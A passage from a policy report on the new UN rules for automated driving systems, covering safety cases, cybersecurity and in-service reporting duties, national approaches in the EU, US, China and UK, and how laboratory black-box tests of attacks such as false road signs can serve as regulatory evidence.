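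The United Nations treaty notice that sets this timetable takes precedence over UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. As of early December 2026, no authority can yet grant an approval under Regulation 185. A maker that claims to have one is mistaken or is referring to another regulation, such as Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

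### What the ADS rules require

The general standard requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task. They do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told WP.29 the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

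The safety management system resembles the one for cybersecurity. It covers the ADS from development until after it goes on sale and requires regular internal and external audits. Each ADS also needs its own safety case, which must describe the system and its ODD and explain how the maker deals with hazards.

The evidence in the safety case must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR, explains that the maker must show that its simulations are credible and that it understands their limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, objects that the draft even covers the qualifications of individual simulation staff.

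If a laboratory simulates a car's recorded reactions in traffic and the maker uses the results in its safety case, an authority can ask how the laboratory validated the simulation. The laboratory should therefore report the track results separately, so that they remain usable if the authority rejects the simulation.

Two provisions of the draft allow for outside checks, but neither guarantees them. Section 5.3.4 requires an independent review of the safety case but does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants makers to be able to use their own staff from a separate department. Section 6.3.3 allows an authority to run its own confirmatory tests "at the option of the Contracting Party", without precisely defining the scenarios. An authority could therefore include a false sign in its tests or run no tests at all.

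The draft does not say how foreseeable a situation must be before the safety case has to cover it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that this leaves makers with "an infinite test space". Published research at least partly resolves this for attacks. Researchers demonstrated attacks using stickers on signs and false lane markings years ago, so a maker could hardly call those unforeseeable. The same applies to any weakness a laboratory has already reported to the maker.

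The rule that an ADS "shall not cause a collision" is also hard to apply to attacks. If a false sign makes a car brake and another car hits it from behind, the person who put up the sign, the ADS and the driver behind may all have contributed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the rule unachievable, partly because sensors can be obscured and other road users behave unpredictably. A laboratory can avoid having to assign blame by reporting what the car does with and without the attack.

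### Cybersecurity in the ADS rules

The draft GTR explicitly protects one component against tampering, the data recorder, which must store safety-related information about the automated driving. Sidley notes that the recorder needs protection against unauthorised access and manipulation.

Negotiators worked on broader provisions until shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a draft on cybersecurity and software updates that the United Kingdom circulated in October 2025. In January 2026, the United States asked that the GTR cover cybersecurity if Regulation 185 did, to keep the two aligned. The UN group on cybersecurity had the subject on its agenda again in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, describes cybersecurity under the final GTR as a responsibility that lasts the vehicle's whole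 life, in line with Regulations 155 and 156.

That description does not make clear what a maker has to prove about a false sign, so an assessor should quote the exact clauses from the two adopted documents. A reference to Regulation 155 would also bring in the uncertainty over false signs, and it would have little practical effect in countries that do not apply the regulation, such as the United States.

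The safety case is a stronger reason to consider attacks, because in it the maker has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Bloomfield and his colleagues argue that this includes the risk from attacks. On this view, the maker has to justify accepting the risk of attacks that would succeed, but the ADS does not have to withstand every attack.

### Reporting attacks after a car goes on sale

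The ADS rules require makers to monitor their vehicles and report safety problems. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck.

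WP.29's guidance document is meant to explain how to apply these duties without adding new ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan to present it to WP.29 in November 2026 and adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest. Its wording can change until it is adopted.

A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would revise the section on cyber incidents. The earlier wording required makers to report "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is an electronic control unit). The proposal would replace this with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU", so makers would have to report a threat even if nobody had yet broken into a vehicle. It would also delete "ADS control channel manipulated" and require reports to align with Regulation 155 in countries that apply it.

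The new wording is broader but still centres on control units. A car may brake for a false sign while every control unit is working correctly. The maker might not treat this as a cyber incident, and if nobody is hurt and the car drives away, it might not be a significant event either. A fleet could therefore brake for the same false sign hundreds of times without triggering an individual report.

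Periodic monitoring could reveal the pattern. GlobalAutoRegs summarises work on warning signs, such as near misses, that the European Commission presented in October 2026. Researchers tested several measures on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. To notice needless braking, a maker would also have to monitor the gap behind the car and check whether hard stops cluster at one place.

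SAFE (2026), a US organisation concerned with energy and national security, warns that standardised data access and reporting could help someone spy on vehicles or reverse-engineer them. It recommends collecting the smallest useful dataset. For an attack report, the authority would mainly need the place, time, software version and the vehicle's reaction.

### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

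In October 2026 Japan proposed a way to deal with end-to-end systems under the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal in three steps: identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and draft amendments. Japan points out that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps. It is concerned that nobody can easily see how the model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

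The proposal contains no requirements yet, but each concern affects attack testing. If behaviour is hard to reproduce, the tester needs more runs. If the cause is hard to find, the maker cannot easily show that it has fixed the weakness itself, rather than one example of it. A car that relies less on maps may lose a useful defence against false signs.

Black-box tests may matter more for these systems because an authority can inspect less inside the model. But passing a test wouldn't show why the car resisted the attack, so it would be a poor basis for predicting how the car handles a different one.

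### The EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The EU requires type approval, and Regulation 155 is mandatory there. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* adds rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, which need no driver to supervise them. It therefore does not cover a Level 3 motorway car, whose driver must take over on request. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, before the UN vote, so an assessor should check for later amendments that align it with Regulation 185.

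In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves them before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the safety standards and investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that belong to the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting a global technical regulation (GTR), and to give notice if they find they cannot adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not make GTR 26 binding, though the GTR may influence what NHTSA regards as good evidence.

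On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance for ADS. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety management, safety cases and advanced testing methods. None has cybersecurity in its title, but the chapters on safety cases or testing could still cover attacks. Laboratories can submit evidence for including them until the end of July 2027, or later if the comment period is extended.

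NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants these reports to include whether the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), whether it began a fallback, and how far such cars have driven in total. These details would help investigators recognise an attack, but the order would still not cover attacks that cause no crash.

China voted for GTR 26 but has not joined the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will not apply there. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said in January 2026 that the planned national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. China also has a mandatory national standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its test methods mainly cover connections, communications, updates and data. A maker that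 wants to sell the same car in Europe and China should therefore expect more prescribed tests in China, but not necessarily any that involve false signs.

The United Kingdom applies the UN system of type approval and is adding a national authorisation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be safe enough without a human monitoring it, and a company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

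British officials have also found weaknesses in Regulation 185. A September 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and vice versa. In another paper, they consider approving an ADS separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several makers after one assessment. They warn that suppliers might withhold information, and suggest still validating the ADS in each vehicle. This makes sense for attack tests, since the same software may react differently with a different camera or brakes.

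### Where a black-box result counts as evidence

A black-box test can support or contradict claims about how a car behaves. It says much less about how a company works.

| Requirement | What a black-box result can support | What needs documents or internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity management system (Regulation 155) | Whether the maker responds to a reported weakness, and how quickly | The processes, responsibilities and supplier agreements |
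| Vehicle risk assessment (Regulation 155) | That a working attack is missing or has too low a rating | The assessment itself and the reasons for its ratings |
| Effective protections (Regulation 155) | How often a named attack succeeds on the finished car | How the protection works, and the maker's own tests |
| Attack detection and logging (Regulation 155) | Whether the car visibly reacts | Whether the log records the attack correctly |
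| Safe software updates (Regulation 156) | Whether an update changes the car's response to an attack | Which approved functions the update affects |
| Driving behaviour (ADS rules) | Braking, steering, handover and stopping under the tested conditions | The cause of the reaction, and how the car handles rare situations |
| Safety management system (ADS rules) | Almost nothing | An audit of the company |
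| Safety case (ADS rules) | Evidence for or against individual claims | The full argument, its assumptions and the remaining evidence |
| Credible simulation (ADS rules) | Track measurements to compare with the maker's predictions | The models, their versions and the validation records |
| Data recorder (ADS rules) | Whether the record of a staged attack matches the laboratory's own, if the laboratory may read it | Protection against tampering, and the meaning of proprietary data |
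| In-service reporting (ADS rules) | A known weakness to look for in the fleet | Fleet data and the maker's investigations |

Evidence that a car fails a security test is usually more useful legally than evidence that it passes. One repeatable attack can disprove a claim that the car withstands that attack, while a pass supports only a narrow claim about the attacks and conditions tested.

How the evidence enters the process depends on who requested the test. A maker can commission the test before approval and include the report in its Regulation 155 documents, which must describe the tests and their outcomes. It can also cite the report in the safety case. The authority will want to know who chose the attacks and whether the maker could withhold unfavourable results, so the contract should settle both points.

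Under the UN system, an authority can also appoint the laboratory as a technical service, an organisation that tests vehicles on its behalf. The laboratory's attacks can then form part of the official tests, and the method has to go into the DETA database with the authority's other criteria.

A laboratory that works independently of the maker and the authority can still trigger legal duties. Once it reports a weakness, the maker has to assess the problem through its management system and, if necessary, fix it within a reasonable time. The laboratory can also send the report to the authority that granted the approval, which checks the maker's yearly reports and can order a remedy or withdraw the certificate. In the United States, anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. Recordings, comparison runs without the attack and a description that lets others repeat the test make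 such a petition harder to dismiss.

### Whether fixed attack tests should be mandatory

Regulators could publish a set of attack tests and require every ADS to pass them. Authorities could then compare cars directly, and makers would know the requirements in advance. At present, two authorities can assess the same protection in different ways, and a maker's choice of attacks may favour its own car.

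Another argument is the need for independence, as Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" without an outside assessment. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated cars detect other road users as well as a person would. The survey did not cover attacks, but the results suggest that the public would accept fixed tests of perception.

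Fixed tests would also suit US law better than the safety case. A federal safety standard must be objective so that carmakers can certify their own cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that "competent and careful" driving does not meet this requirement. A test that specifies the sign, speed and maximum braking rate could meet it. The Alliance has not called for attack tests, and it opposes confirmatory tests that duplicate the carmaker's own.

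The main objection is that makers would tune their cars to the test. An engineer can train a network to recognise every published sticker while similar stickers still fool it. A badly designed test could even reward cars that ignore genuine temporary speed limits.

Published attacks also become outdated faster than treaties can be amended. The GTR took about ten years to complete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafts of the next amendments to the ADS rules are due by January 2028, and final drafts a year later. A fixed list can also omit known attacks. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 still doesn't name lane detection or sign recognition, although researchers had publicly attacked both before WP.29 adopted the regulation.

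These objections are strongest against a test that never changes and replaces all others. Regulators could instead fix the procedure, the measurements and the pass criterion, but keep some of the attack patterns secret. For example, a laboratory could test each car with 20 published signs and 20 unpublished ones of the same type. If the car failed on none of the published signs but eight of the unpublished ones, it would likely have been tuned to the published signs, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the laboratory used ten signs of each kind and the car failed on none of the published signs but four of the unpublished ones, the figure would be about 9%, so a test that small could not establish whether the car had been tuned.

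A mandatory test of this kind would be a worthwhile minimum. Even a car tuned to the published signs would withstand the most likely attackers, who copy what they find online. The maker would still have to search for new attacks and defend its safety case. Authorities would need to share the secret patterns and replace them regularly, because a country that recognises another's approval has to trust that the car faced an equally difficult test. DETA already gives them a secure place to exchange methods, but someone would have to pay for new patterns and decide when an old one had leaked.
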